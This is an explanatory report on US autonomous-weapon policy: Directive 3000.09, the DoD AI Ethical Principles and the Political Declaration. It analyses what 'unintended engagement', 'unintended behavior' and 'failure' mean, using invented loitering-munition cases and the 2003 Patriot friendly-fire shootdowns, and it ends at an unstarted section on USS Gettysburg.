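# "Unintended engagement" and "unintended behavior" as grounds for deactivating weapons

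## The texts and what they cover

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator. United States policy uses two phrases for cases in which such a weapon does something nobody wanted. The Department of Defense officially defines an "unintended engagement" roughly as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. "Unintended behavior" is broader and has no official definition, but official texts call for the ability to disengage a system (break off what it is doing) or deactivate it (switch it off) when such behavior occurs.

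In a hypothetical case, a ground unit launches a loitering munition, an armed drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. The crew has set it to search a box ten kilometers on a side for enemy air-defense radars for forty minutes. Halfway through, it leaves the search pattern the crew knows from training and begins to circle a row of parked trucks near the edge of the box. The screen shows no fault. One of the trucks may carry a type of military radar that never came up in testing, in which case the weapon is working better than anyone foresaw, or it may carry a civilian weather radar. The operator has perhaps thirty seconds to abort. The munition has not struck anything, so no unintended engagement has occurred, but whether there is unintended behavior depends on what that phrase means.

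### The three texts

If this crew is American, the relevant rules come from a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, a set of Pentagon principles for artificial intelligence (AI) and an international declaration. These texts differ a good deal in who must follow them and how strictly.

Directive 3000.09 is the oldest of the texts. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on January 25, 2023. It assigns responsibilities for developing and using autonomous functions in weapons and sets guidelines to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements. The same words appeared in the 2012 version,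 which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when it came out.

The directive applies directly only to the department's own components, including the Secretary's office, the military services, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands and the defense agencies. It affects manufacturers indirectly, because the services may support only systems that meet its standards. It is binding policy within the department but not a statute, so the department can rewrite it without asking Congress. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office when the directive was reissued in 2023, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Breaking Defense reported.

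The directive adds a senior review for many autonomous weapons. The under secretary for policy, a second under secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The second under secretary is different each time. Some uses are exempt, including operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by engaging materiel rather than people. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation, records an enacted provision on the notification of waivers under the directive. A statute therefore now refers to the directive by number, but the directive's definitions are still the department's own.

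The DoD AI Ethical Principles are shorter and broader, applying to the department's AI capabilities generally. The Secretary of Defense adopted them in a memorandum of February 21, 2020. The five principles are that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The phrase "unintended behavior" comes from the governable principle, which commits the department to building AI so that people can disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show such behavior.

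The principles have more authority over weapons than a memorandum alone would give them. The Department of Defense reproduced all five in the 2023 directive and ordered that AI capabilities in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be consistent with them. The governable principle therefore applies to a munition with AI in it as part of a directive, but to logistics software as a statement of departmental policy.

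That difference can matter in practice. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog, published on October 14, 2026. The review covered six "responsible AI" tenets, which grew out of the earlier ethical principles and which the Pentagon circulated in a 2021 memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the tenets are "a memo" and "not a department instruction". The GAO surveyed ten officials, each involved with a different AI weapon or tool. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, some of them at an early stage, and its questions concerned the tenets rather than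 the 2020 principles. It does not show how many weapons lack an off switch, but it suggests that guidance in memo form reaches program offices unevenly.

The US State Department presented the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, at a summit on military AI in The Hague, and released a revised version that November. The Declaration is addressed to the states that endorse it and aims to build common expectations of responsible conduct in developing, deploying and using military AI. One of its measures is a safeguard closely modeled on the governable principle, and it uses the same undefined phrase. The Declaration is not legally binding, though an endorsing government that ignores it may lose credibility with the others. The State Department counted 58 endorsing states in late November 2024, and the number may have changed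 since.

### Basic terms

The Department of Defense classifies these weapons by what an operator must still do after activation. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may still find, track and rank potential targets, time the shot, or steer the munition to the target. One example is a homing missile that a pilot fires at a particular aircraft.

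The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on what counts as a "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks counts, but a model of tank does not. A weapon sent against a particular column on a particular road is therefore semi-autonomous, while a weapon sent to attack any tank of a certain model in a valley is autonomous, even if the same hardware can do both. The munition in the invented case is autonomous because it looks for a class of object rather than a particular radar.

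An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon designed to let operators intervene and end engagements, including after a failure, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The usual example is a gun that defends a ship against missiles arriving too fast for anyone to approve each shot. Supervision depends on operators having enough time to act, so an abort button that takes effect after the munition has struck would not satisfy the definition.

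The definition of an autonomous weapon system has changed little since 2012. The older text, as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it, referred to intervention "by a human operator", and the 2023 text has "by an operator". The deletion of "human" is not significant, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

In 2026 a Defense Department official told reporters that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive does not contain that phrase. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and people can exercise judgment when they choose the area, the target type and the time limit as well as when they approve a shot. Someone who took "in the loop" to mean approval of every attack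 would misread the directive, because it defines autonomous weapons as those that can attack without such approval.

Four further terms recur in the rules, and the directive's glossary has no definition for any of them. Ordinary military usage supplies the meaning:

- An *engagement* is a use of force by a weapon against a particular target, from the decision to attack to the effect.
- *Rules of engagement* (ROE) are orders stating when, where and against whom force may be used. In the invented case they might forbid any strike within 300 meters of a village.
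- *Commander's intent* is a commander's statement of the purpose and desired result of an operation, for instance to open a corridor for aircraft before dawn. It guides subordinates when the plan no longer fits the situation.
- *Collateral damage* is incidental harm to civilians or civilian objects in an attack on a lawful target. The law of war tolerates some of it, so its mere presence does not make an engagement unintended.

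### What falls inside and outside

The directive covers the design, testing and employment of weapons, including those that use non-lethal or non-kinetic force, such as an autonomous weapon that disables electronics without destroying anything. It excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand, mines, unexploded ordnance and any autonomous system that is not a weapon system. It also excludes early scientific and technical research, as Horowitz told reporters in the briefing that Breaking Defense covered.

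The department deliberately excluded cyber systems from the directive. Horowitz explained in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) that other policies already govern these systems and that the department saw no need to add a cyber requirement. An autonomous cyber tool that damages the wrong network may break several other rules, but the directive's rules on unintended engagements do not cover it.

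The AI principles and the Declaration instead cover AI in military use, whether or not it is attached to a weapon. They include software that sorts intelligence or plans supply routes, as well as unarmed drones, so a system can show unintended behavior even if no weapon is fired. A weapon can also be autonomous without containing AI, since the directive has separate provisions "for systems incorporating AI capabilities", which would be unnecessary if every system did. The two scopes therefore overlap, but each includes systems that the other does not. The table applies both scopes to four invented events involving American systems.

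| Event | Directive 3000.09 | AI Ethical Principles | Political Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| An autonomous munition with AI strikes a truck that nobody meant to attack | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| An unarmed reconnaissance drone with AI navigation flies out of its assigned area | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| A cyber tool with AI spreads to a network outside the operation | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
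| An autonomous defensive gun with fixed firing rules and no AI shoots at a friendly aircraft | Covered | Not covered | Doubtful |

The last entry is doubtful because the Declaration has "autonomy" in its title, while its safeguard on stopping systems concerns AI capabilities.

Targeting software is a borderline case under the directive. A program that fuses sensor data and proposes targets does not fire anything itself, but it may in effect select the target. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for changing the definition of a weapon system so that this whole chain of software counts as one in its own right. If the Pentagon did so, the directive's duty to prevent unintended engagements would begin earlier, when a wrong target first appears on screen.

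### The update ordered in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gives the Secretary of War 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and provides for a review every year after that. (Since September 2025 the Defense Department has used "Department of War" as a secondary name.) The memorandum also rescinds the previous administration's national security memorandum on AI.

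No new version appeared on time. The Pentagon was still working on it in late September, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»* ("Death by a thousand cuts"), a Russian-language summary of reporting by *The Washington Post*. Web and news searches on December 4, 2026 also found no reissued directive, so the January 2023 definitions still appear to be the current public ones. A very recent or little-noticed reissue remains possible, and checking the department's issuances website could rule it out.

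The order suggests some of what might change. The update must "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" and fit a general policy that military AI be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that no vendor be able to disable it. The White House defined controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This is close to the governable principle, but the trigger is different because someone has to judge when corrective action is needed. The memorandum uses neither "unintended engagement" nor "unintended behavior". The drafters are free to keep both phrases, define the undefined one or leave them out.

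Outside the government, the argument has been mostly about the meaning of "autonomous weapon". Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favors updating the existing definitions over replacing them. Horowitz called the changes in the last revision, in 2023, "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" and attributed their timing to a rule that directives come up for renewal every ten years. The current revision follows a political order, and American diplomacy suggests that the wording will be looser. RTVI, citing the same *Post* report, says that American and Russian diplomats had requirements for "predictable" and "reliable" operation and for human checks on AI-selected targets removed from a draft text on autonomous weapons at a United Nations session in Geneva that ended on September 4. But a negotiating position on an international text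 is weak evidence about a domestic directive, and the Pentagon may well keep standards for itself that it doesn't want others to impose.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, and its planners aim for a first operating capability by October 1, 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The directive applies to all combatant commands, so it would cover this one too. Some of the new rules may never be public, because NSPM-11 also provides for a classified annex on sensitive national security issues, due on the same day as the directive.

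## What counts as an unintended engagement

In the glossary of the Department of Defense's 2023 directive, an unintended engagement is a use of force "against persons or objects" when "commanders or operators" had not meant them to be targets of US military operations. It also covers "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", meaning levels "beyond those consistent with the law of war, ROE, and commander's intent". Many cases are simple. If the loitering munition in the invented example dives on a school bus, the definition applies because nobody meant to attack the bus. Other cases depend on how one reads a single word, such as "against" or "or".

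### The definition phrase by phrase

Only a use of force can be an unintended engagement. The department treats target selection, in which someone or something identifies a target for engagement, as a separate step. The munition circling the parked trucks would not have used force just by selecting one of them. If it selected the wrong truck and the operator aborted in time, that would be a close call, not an unintended engagement. Non-kinetic force counts too, so a jammer that blinds the wrong radar has used force against it.

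"Persons or objects" has no qualifier, so the phrase covers friendly troops and allied vehicles as well as civilians. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the pending revision's risks to American servicemembers, allies and partners, and DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that weaker safeguards would risk "friendly fire and civilian harm". The phrase also covers enemy property. If a munition burns down a fuel depot that a commander wanted to capture intact, the engagement was unintended even though the depot was a lawful target.

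An attack can also be unlawful and intended. A commander who knowingly orders a strike on a working clinic may commit a war crime, but the strike is not an unintended engagement, because the commander meant to hit the clinic. Lawfulness is part of the definition only in the clause on collateral damage.

A lack of intention is enough, so an engagement can be unintended even if nobody had put the object on a no-strike list or thought about it at all. The reference to the targets of "U.S. military operations" is a little broader than one would expect. Suppose a crew's munition destroys a command post that the crew knew nothing about but that another American unit planned to bomb that evening. Read literally, the definition doesn't cover this strike, because a commander intended the post as a target of American operations. The drafters probably meant the people in charge of the particular weapon,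 since the directive elsewhere ties each engagement to the time and area that its commander and operator intend.

Collateral damage makes an engagement unintended only if the damage is unacceptable; otherwise the word "unacceptable" in the clause would be redundant. Suppose planners estimate that a strike on a radar will shatter the windows of an empty warehouse next door, and the commander accepts this. The munition hits the radar and the windows shatter. This is not an unintended engagement, because the weapon struck its intended target and the damage stayed within the limits. Damage can be acceptable without having been foreseen, so the answer would be the same if the strike also flattened a shed that was missing from the map, provided that this loss was within the limits too.

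The limits on acceptable damage come from the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent. The law of war forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. Rules of engagement can be stricter, for instance by forbidding any strike likely to injure a civilian. A commander's intent can be stricter still, for instance by ruling out damage to a civilian road bridge that relief convoys need the next morning. Acceptable damage has to be consistent with all three, so the strictest sets the threshold. One could also read the clause as requiring damage beyond all three limits, but then rules of engagement stricter than the law would have no effect on the definition.

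The law of war is hard to use as a measure here because an attack's lawfulness depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, while the glossary refers to levels of damage. A strike can be lawful on the information available and still kill far more people than anyone expected. Commander's intent covers most of these cases, since a commander who expected a strike to break a few windows did not accept the collapse of an apartment block.

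The department accepts some risk that unintended engagements will occur. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive and later annotated its successor, noted in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the department wants failures at "acceptable levels" and does not expect zero. This tolerance for how often a weapon may fail is separate from the collateral-damage clause, which limits how much incidental harm a strike may do. A strike that exceeds those limits is an unintended engagement even if the weapon's overall record meets its reviewers' requirements.

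### The 2012 wording

In 2023 the Department of Defense changed two phrases in the definition from its 2012 directive. It replaced force "resulting in damage to" persons or objects with force "against" them, and the intentions of "human operators" with those of "commanders or operators". The clause on collateral damage stayed the same. An amendment in May 2017 had changed only titles and references, and the definition in the amended copy matches the one the Federation of American Scientists quoted when the directive first came out.

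The change about damage matters most for shots that miss. If the munition mistakes a farm truck for a radar, dives at it and lands in a ditch without damaging anything, the 2023 definition applies because the munition used force against the truck. The 2012 definition, which requires damage, would not apply.

The result is different if the munition is aimed at a real enemy radar but drifts off course and destroys a farmhouse. Under the 2012 wording, this was an unintended engagement, at least on its face, because the force damaged an object that no operator intended as a target. Under the 2023 wording, the answer depends on what "against" means. If it means "directed at", the farmhouse is collateral damage, which counts only if it is unacceptable. If it means "landing on", the farmhouse counts regardless. "Directed at" is the better reading, since otherwise all collateral damage would count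 and "unacceptable" would again have no function. A shot at the radar that lands in an empty field is not an unintended engagement under either version.

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic argued that the new wording narrowed the definition. On their reading, the department would still try to avoid weapons that target a civilian, but would take no steps to avoid weapons that harm civilians by damaging the infrastructure they depend on. An unnamed defense official had defended the change at a briefing for civil society groups on January 30, 2023, saying that its purpose was to broaden the definition to cover "anything that is targeted, that wasn't designed to be targeted".

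The official is right about the truck and the ditch, and the critics have a point about the farmhouse, but they leave out the collateral-damage clause, which the revision kept. A strike that cuts off a town's water would still be an unintended engagement if the damage went beyond the law of war, the rules of engagement or the commander's intent. The revision therefore narrows the definition only for stray damage within those limits, which the 2012 text may not have covered either, because it also used the word "unacceptable".

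The official referred to what a weapon "was designed" to target, which depends on its engineers, but the glossary refers to commanders and operators. The remark was also oral and is known from notes taken by Human Rights Watch, so it is weak evidence of how the department applies the definition. Scharre annotated only the changes he thought most significant and did not comment on this one.

### When commander and operator disagree

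The other change in 2023 was to add commanders, and the word "or" leaves it unclear what happens when a commander and an operator intend different targets. In ordinary English, it can mean that an engagement is unintended if at least one of them did not intend the target, or that it is unintended only if neither did.

An engagement can match the commander's intent but not the operator's, or the reverse, as two hypothetical cases show. In the first, the commander has ordered attacks on every enemy air-defense radar in a designated area. The operator sees the munition turn toward a truck, mistakes it for a civilian vehicle and sends an abort command too late. The truck is an enemy radar, so the commander intended the strike but the operator did not. In the second, the operator targets a bridge because its loss would slow the enemy, although the commander wanted to keep it, and the weapon destroys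 the bridge as the operator instructed.

The table shows whether the engagement is unintended under each version of the definition.

| Commander intended the target | Operator intended the target | 2012 wording | 2023, either-person reading | 2023, neither-person reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No (the late abort) | Yes | Yes | No |
| No | Yes (the bridge) | No | Yes | No |
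| No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The addition of commanders therefore widened the definition on the either-person reading and narrowed it on the neither-person reading.

The rest of the directive supports the either-person reading. Three of its requirements refer to "commander and operator" intentions or intent, including one that a weapon's design must account for risks to non-targets. An engagement that must be consistent with both people's intentions fails that requirement if it conflicts with either person's. In the bridge case, the neither-person reading would also oddly count the strike as intended because of an operator's mistake or disobedience, despite the commander's wishes.

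Few officers, however, would report the late abort as an unintended engagement, since the weapon destroyed exactly what the commander had ordered it to destroy. The bridge, too, may look more like a disciplinary matter than a problem with the weapon. A compromise would be to count only the intention of whichever of the two people had authority to choose the target. This fits the way armed forces work, but the glossary does not rank intentions by authority.

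### Intending a class and intending an object

A commander who authorizes an autonomous weapon to attack "any air-defense radar" in a designated area has not chosen the particular radar it attacks, and may not know that the radar exists. Whether the commander intended to attack that radar depends on what "intended" means.

On an object reading, people intend a target only if they have that particular thing in mind. On a description reading, they intend whatever fits the description they have authorized. (Philosophers draw a similar distinction with the Latin terms *de re*, "about the thing", and *de dicto*, "about what is said".)

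The object reading cannot be the general rule. If every attack on a target that no person had individually selected were unintended, the department's senior review would exist to approve weapons whose normal use is what the directive aims to prevent. The directive also refers to the "intended target sets" of autonomous weapons and requires a new review when these change substantially. People can intend a set of targets, such as radars of certain types, without knowing each target in it.

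The object reading is more plausible for semi-autonomous weapons, because their operator must select an individual target or a specific target group. Scharre called the 2023 definition of such a group the most significant clarification in the directive. Tan gives an example that the definition does not settle. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a specific formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. Tan considers it uncertain whether the swarm may then search for the tanks one by one, and suggests that doing so would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original order.

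Suppose a commander orders a drone swarm to attack a formation of enemy tanks, and the swarm destroys a tank from a different enemy unit parked nearby. Although that tank was a lawful target, destroying it was an unintended engagement if the commander meant only the formation, but not if the commander meant any enemy tank in the area. The drones may be unable to tell the tanks apart, and the order may not make clear which the commander meant.

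A commander's description of a target also differs from the version in the weapon's software. Tan cites the Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that finds and destroys enemy radar emitters and arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. A seeker of this kind can detect a radar signal but can at best infer whether the radar belongs to an enemy. Because the glossary refers to what people intended, the commander's description is the standard, and a strike that perfectly matches the programmed signature can still be an unintended engagement.

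Four cases show how the two readings work:

- In a correct match, the munition finds an enemy air-defense radar that nobody knew about. The strike is intended on the description reading and unintended on the object reading.
- A decoy is a device that imitates a radar in order to draw fire. It does not fit the description "air-defense radar", so the strike is unintended on the description reading, even if the only loss is a munition. On the object reading it is unintended if the software chose the decoy. If an operator picked out that very device on a screen, however, the operator did intend to hit it, although under a false belief about what it was.
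- A civilian weather radar that the software or a person misreads as military gives the same pattern with worse results. The strike is unintended on the description reading, no matter who misread the radar. On the object reading it becomes intended as soon as an operator singles out the weather radar by mistake, which would exclude some of the errors that the directive is most concerned to prevent.
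- An enemy radar beside a hospital fits the description, so the strike is intended on the description reading unless it causes unacceptable damage to the hospital. On the object reading it is unintended from the start, unless someone chose that radar individually.

The hospital case is harder to classify if the rules of engagement forbid strikes within 300 meters of a hospital and the munition destroys the radar without harming anyone else. If the ban is part of the commander's description, the radar was never an intended target and the strike was an unintended engagement. If the ban is a separate rule, the strike broke the rules of engagement but was not an unintended engagement, because it caused no unacceptable collateral damage. It makes more sense to treat such limits as part of what the commander intended. The directive already does this for time and place, so an enemy radar outside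 the box, or one that the munition strikes in the forty-first minute, is not an intended target. Scharre pointed out that the 2023 text added geographic limits to the older time limit and left room for others.

Events after launch can also change whether an object fits the target description. Friendly troops might capture an enemy radar ten minutes after launch, and the munition might destroy it five minutes later. The radar would have fitted the description at launch but not when the munition struck, so it would be strange to call that strike intended.

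The one real weakness of the description reading is that a looser description leaves fewer strikes that can count as unintended. If a commander authorizes attacks on "any vehicle in the box", nearly every strike on a vehicle there is intended. Such an order would probably violate the law of war in an inhabited area, but the drivers killed would not count as unintended targets. A low number of unintended engagements may therefore result from either an accurate weapon or careless orders.

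### Results and conduct

Whether an engagement is unintended depends on what the weapon used force against, regardless of how it came to do so. If a software fault makes the munition abandon its search pattern and fly erratically, but it happens to destroy an enemy radar inside the box and within the forty minutes, there has been no unintended engagement. It would be an unintended engagement if the munition worked perfectly but destroyed an allied radar because the crew had entered the wrong coordinates for the box. In 2012, the Federation of American Scientists described unintended engagements as resulting from a failure, but the glossary entry itself contains no such condition.

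A definition based on results helps the people who test weapons. The department requires testing to a standard that reflects the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. Evaluators can place radars, decoys and ordinary trucks on a range and record what the weapon attacks, without having to explain how its software reached each decision. After a real strike, investigators can compare what the weapon hit with what its commander and operator wanted.

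An unintended engagement gives no warning, so a weapon deactivated on these grounds has already used force. A single munition that explodes on impact leaves nothing to deactivate, but if the weapon is a defensive gun or a swarm that can attack again, an unintended engagement is a strong reason to stop it before it does.

The table below applies the 2023 definition to a case in which a commander has authorized forty minutes of attacks on any enemy air-defense radar inside the box. "Yes" means the event is an unintended engagement. The software selected the target unless the table lists an operator's choice.

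| Event | Description reading | Object reading | What decides the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The munition destroys an enemy radar that nobody knew about | No | Yes | Whether fitting the description is enough |
| It destroys a decoy | Yes | Yes | A decoy is not a radar |
| It destroys an enemy radar beside a hospital, with damage within all limits | No | Yes | The collateral damage is acceptable |
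| It destroys the same radar, with damage beyond the rules of engagement | Yes | Yes | The collateral damage is unacceptable |
| It destroys a civilian weather radar | Yes | Yes | The radar is not an enemy air-defense radar |
| It destroys a weather radar that an operator chose by mistake | Yes | No | Whether a mistaken choice counts as intention |
| It dives at a farm truck and misses, damaging nothing | Yes | Yes | Force "against" an object is enough (the 2012 wording required damage) |
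| It destroys an enemy radar outside the box | Yes | Yes | The area limit is part of what the commander intended |
| It destroys an enemy radar after the operator's abort command came too late | Yes on the either-person reading, no on the neither-person reading | Yes | The meaning of "or" |
| It circles parked trucks and flies away | No | No | There was no use of force |

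## How unintended engagements relate to system failure

A weapon can work perfectly and still cause an unintended engagement, for instance if its crew enters the wrong coordinates. Directive 3000.09 is nevertheless meant to prevent unintended engagements by minimizing "failures", a term that covers much more than broken equipment in the directive.

### The definition of failure

The Department of Defense defines a failure as "an actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or the inability of a system "to perform as intended or designed". Its open-ended list of causes includes malfunctions, software coding errors, human error, faulty interaction between people and the machine, and degraded communications. It also includes cyberattacks, tampering in the supply chain, jamming, spoofing (feeding a sensor or receiver false signals), decoys and other enemy actions, as well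 as "unanticipated situations on the battlefield".

Only malfunctions and coding errors are clearly defects in the machine. If the loitering munition dives at a convincing decoy, it has failed in the directive's sense even though nothing in it was broken.

The list is one of causes, and a cause does not always produce a failure. A crew member who types a wrong coordinate and corrects it before launch has made an error, but the weapon can still do everything it is supposed to do. A surprise on the battlefield is equally harmless if the weapon copes with it. (Whether surprising but permitted behavior is a reason to stop a weapon is a separate matter.)

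Human error is easier to classify as a system failure if the crew is part of the system. The directive leaves the definition of "weapon system" to the department's dictionary of military terms, which has long included personnel. Under that definition, when a crew misreads its screen, part of the system has not performed as intended.

A weapon can also perform as designed but not as intended. This would happen if engineers programmed the munition to attack anything that emits on certain frequencies, and it attacked a weather radar that nobody wanted it to attack. The phrase "as intended or designed" could mean that a weapon fails only if it performs neither as intended nor as designed. More probably, either shortfall is enough, because a weapon fooled by a decoy usually still works as designed, and decoys would otherwise hardly belong on the list of causes of failure.

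The word "perceived" widens the definition further. If the crew in the invented case believes something is wrong with the circling munition, that counts as a perceived loss of function, and so as a failure, even if the munition is working well. The directive does not specify whose perception counts. Including perceived failures makes sense for an operator who has thirty seconds to act and cannot diagnose a fault in that time. Equipment also sometimes fails without anyone noticing, which can be more dangerous than a false alarm.

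### Acceptable levels

The glossary entry also explains that minimizing failures means making unintended engagements rare enough, and their effects limited enough, to stay at "acceptable levels" while weapons still accomplish their missions. It does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". A ship's gun that never fires will never hit a friendly aircraft, but it also will not stop a missile that could kill the crew.

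The directive therefore tolerates some unintended engagements in advance, but it sets no numerical limit. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". The testing standard covers both the probability and the consequences of unintended engagements, so the acceptable level can differ from one weapon to another. For example, a jammer that occasionally disables the wrong radio for an hour might be acceptable at an error rate that would rule out a weapon with a large warhead.

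One unintended engagement does not by itself prove a weapon unfit. Suppose reviewers approve a weapon on the understanding that about one engagement in a thousand will be unintended. They should then expect roughly one unintended engagement in the first thousand, but one within the first twenty is more worrying. A weapon with the approved rate has about a 2 percent chance of exactly one unintended engagement in twenty, while a weapon with a true rate of one in fifty has about a 27 percent chance. The early unintended engagement is therefore about fourteen times as likely if the weapon has the higher rate. This is substantial evidence against the weapon, though how much it should change reviewers' minds also depends on how good the earlier testing was.

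These figures assume that engagements are independent, which is often untrue of software. If a coding error makes a munition classify one type of weather radar as military, the munition will probably misclassify the next radar of that type too, as will every other munition with the same code. The cause of a single unintended engagement can therefore matter more than the number of successful engagements before it.

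### How the two combine

Failure and unintended engagement can occur together or separately. The table gives an invented example of each combination.

| | Unintended engagement | No unintended engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | Enemy spoofing draws the munition to a civilian weather radar, which it destroys | Jamming cuts off the munition's navigation and it crashes in an empty field |
| No failure | An operator knowingly defies the commander and uses a weapon to destroy a bridge that the commander wanted to keep | The munition destroys an enemy radar inside the box and within the forty minutes |

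It is hard to find an example of an unintended engagement without a failure. The bridge example qualifies because the weapon did exactly what its operator wanted, and the operator's deliberate disobedience is not an error. But it counts as an unintended engagement only if the definition covers targets that either the commander or the operator did not intend. Most other candidates involve failures. For example, a munition with an approved error rate of one in a thousand meets its specification if it makes its one expected mistake, but it has not performed as intended.

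An unintended engagement is therefore almost always a sign of failure, but many failures do not cause one. A count of unintended engagements would not include a fault that has not yet sent a weapon at the wrong target, even though that fault may be the only warning.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Patriot is a ground-based missile defense system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it was assigned to stop ballistic missiles and had no assigned role against aircraft, though its batteries could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. Patriot batteries still shot down two allied aircraft, killing three crew members. The directive did not yet exist, so its definitions can be applied to these shootdowns only in hindsight.

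The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of March 22. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of a board of inquiry. Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by characteristics such as their flight profile and the lack of a reply to an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, a coded query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. As the Tornado began its descent, its profile met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the Patriot crew's radar display showed one coming directly toward them. The crew sent an IFF query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defense, as their rules of engagement allowed.

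The board listed eight contributory factors, of which several had nothing to do with broken equipment:

- The criteria in the computer were very broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.
- The rules of engagement were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing at a misclassified friendly aircraft.
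- The crew's training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighboring battery and lacked a wider picture of the airspace. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked without a direct link to its headquarters.
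- The battery had not loaded the codes for one of the two relevant IFF modes.

The Tornado's own IFF equipment also had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The remaining factors were the routing of aircraft and misleading instructions on flying without IFF.

US Central Command, which ran the war, put more weight on the Tornado's equipment. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the command's officials said a failure in the IFF transponder led to the misidentification, and that its investigators found no negligence. This is compatible with the British explanation, since the board agreed that a reply would have prevented the engagement. But it doesn't explain why a missing reply and an ordinary descent were enough to make an aircraft look like a missile.

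According to the board, Patriot's classification software behaved as designed, because the Tornado met the criteria that people had programmed. The engagement was still unintended. The crew selected the Tornado on their screen, but they meant to fire at an anti-radiation missile. "Failure" also applies, because the system could not do what people intended it to do, which was to shoot at enemy missiles and spare friendly aircraft. Human-machine interaction and poor communications both contributed. If "failure" meant only a malfunction, the only clear failure would be that of a device on the Tornado.

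The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18 in early April. Central Command found that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command center all mistook it for an incoming Iraqi missile (*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, The Washington Post, 2004). This engagement was unintended for the same reason as the first, and that mistake is enough to make it a failure. It is less clear whether the software behaved as designed. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and warned that the data were often insufficient to establish exact causes.

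The board concluded that Patriot was a poor match for the conditions. It was designed to operate largely automatically, which suited heavy missile attacks, but in thirty days it engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. With some 60 Patriot units in the field, the board estimated that there were millions of possible encounters between a battery and a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could kill someone. For example, if each encounter had a one-in-a-million chance of ending in a mistaken shot, two million encounters would produce two such shots on average.

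What counts as an "acceptable level" also depends heavily on the measure used. Patriot shot down only about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties, but it engaged nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft, so almost one engagement in five was a mistake. The directive does not specify which of these measures reviewers should use, and a weapon could easily pass on one and fail on the other.

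The Defense Science Board nonetheless called the missile defense "a substantial success", because none of the ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged did any damage. It recommended fixing the IFF system, sharing more information between air defense systems, and giving operators more oversight and control. It did not recommend withdrawing Patriot. One would expect this under a policy that accepts some level of unintended engagements, but tolerating some mistakes did not excuse leaving known causes in place. The board noted that IFF had already performed poorly in many training exercises.

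### USS Gettysburg in 2024

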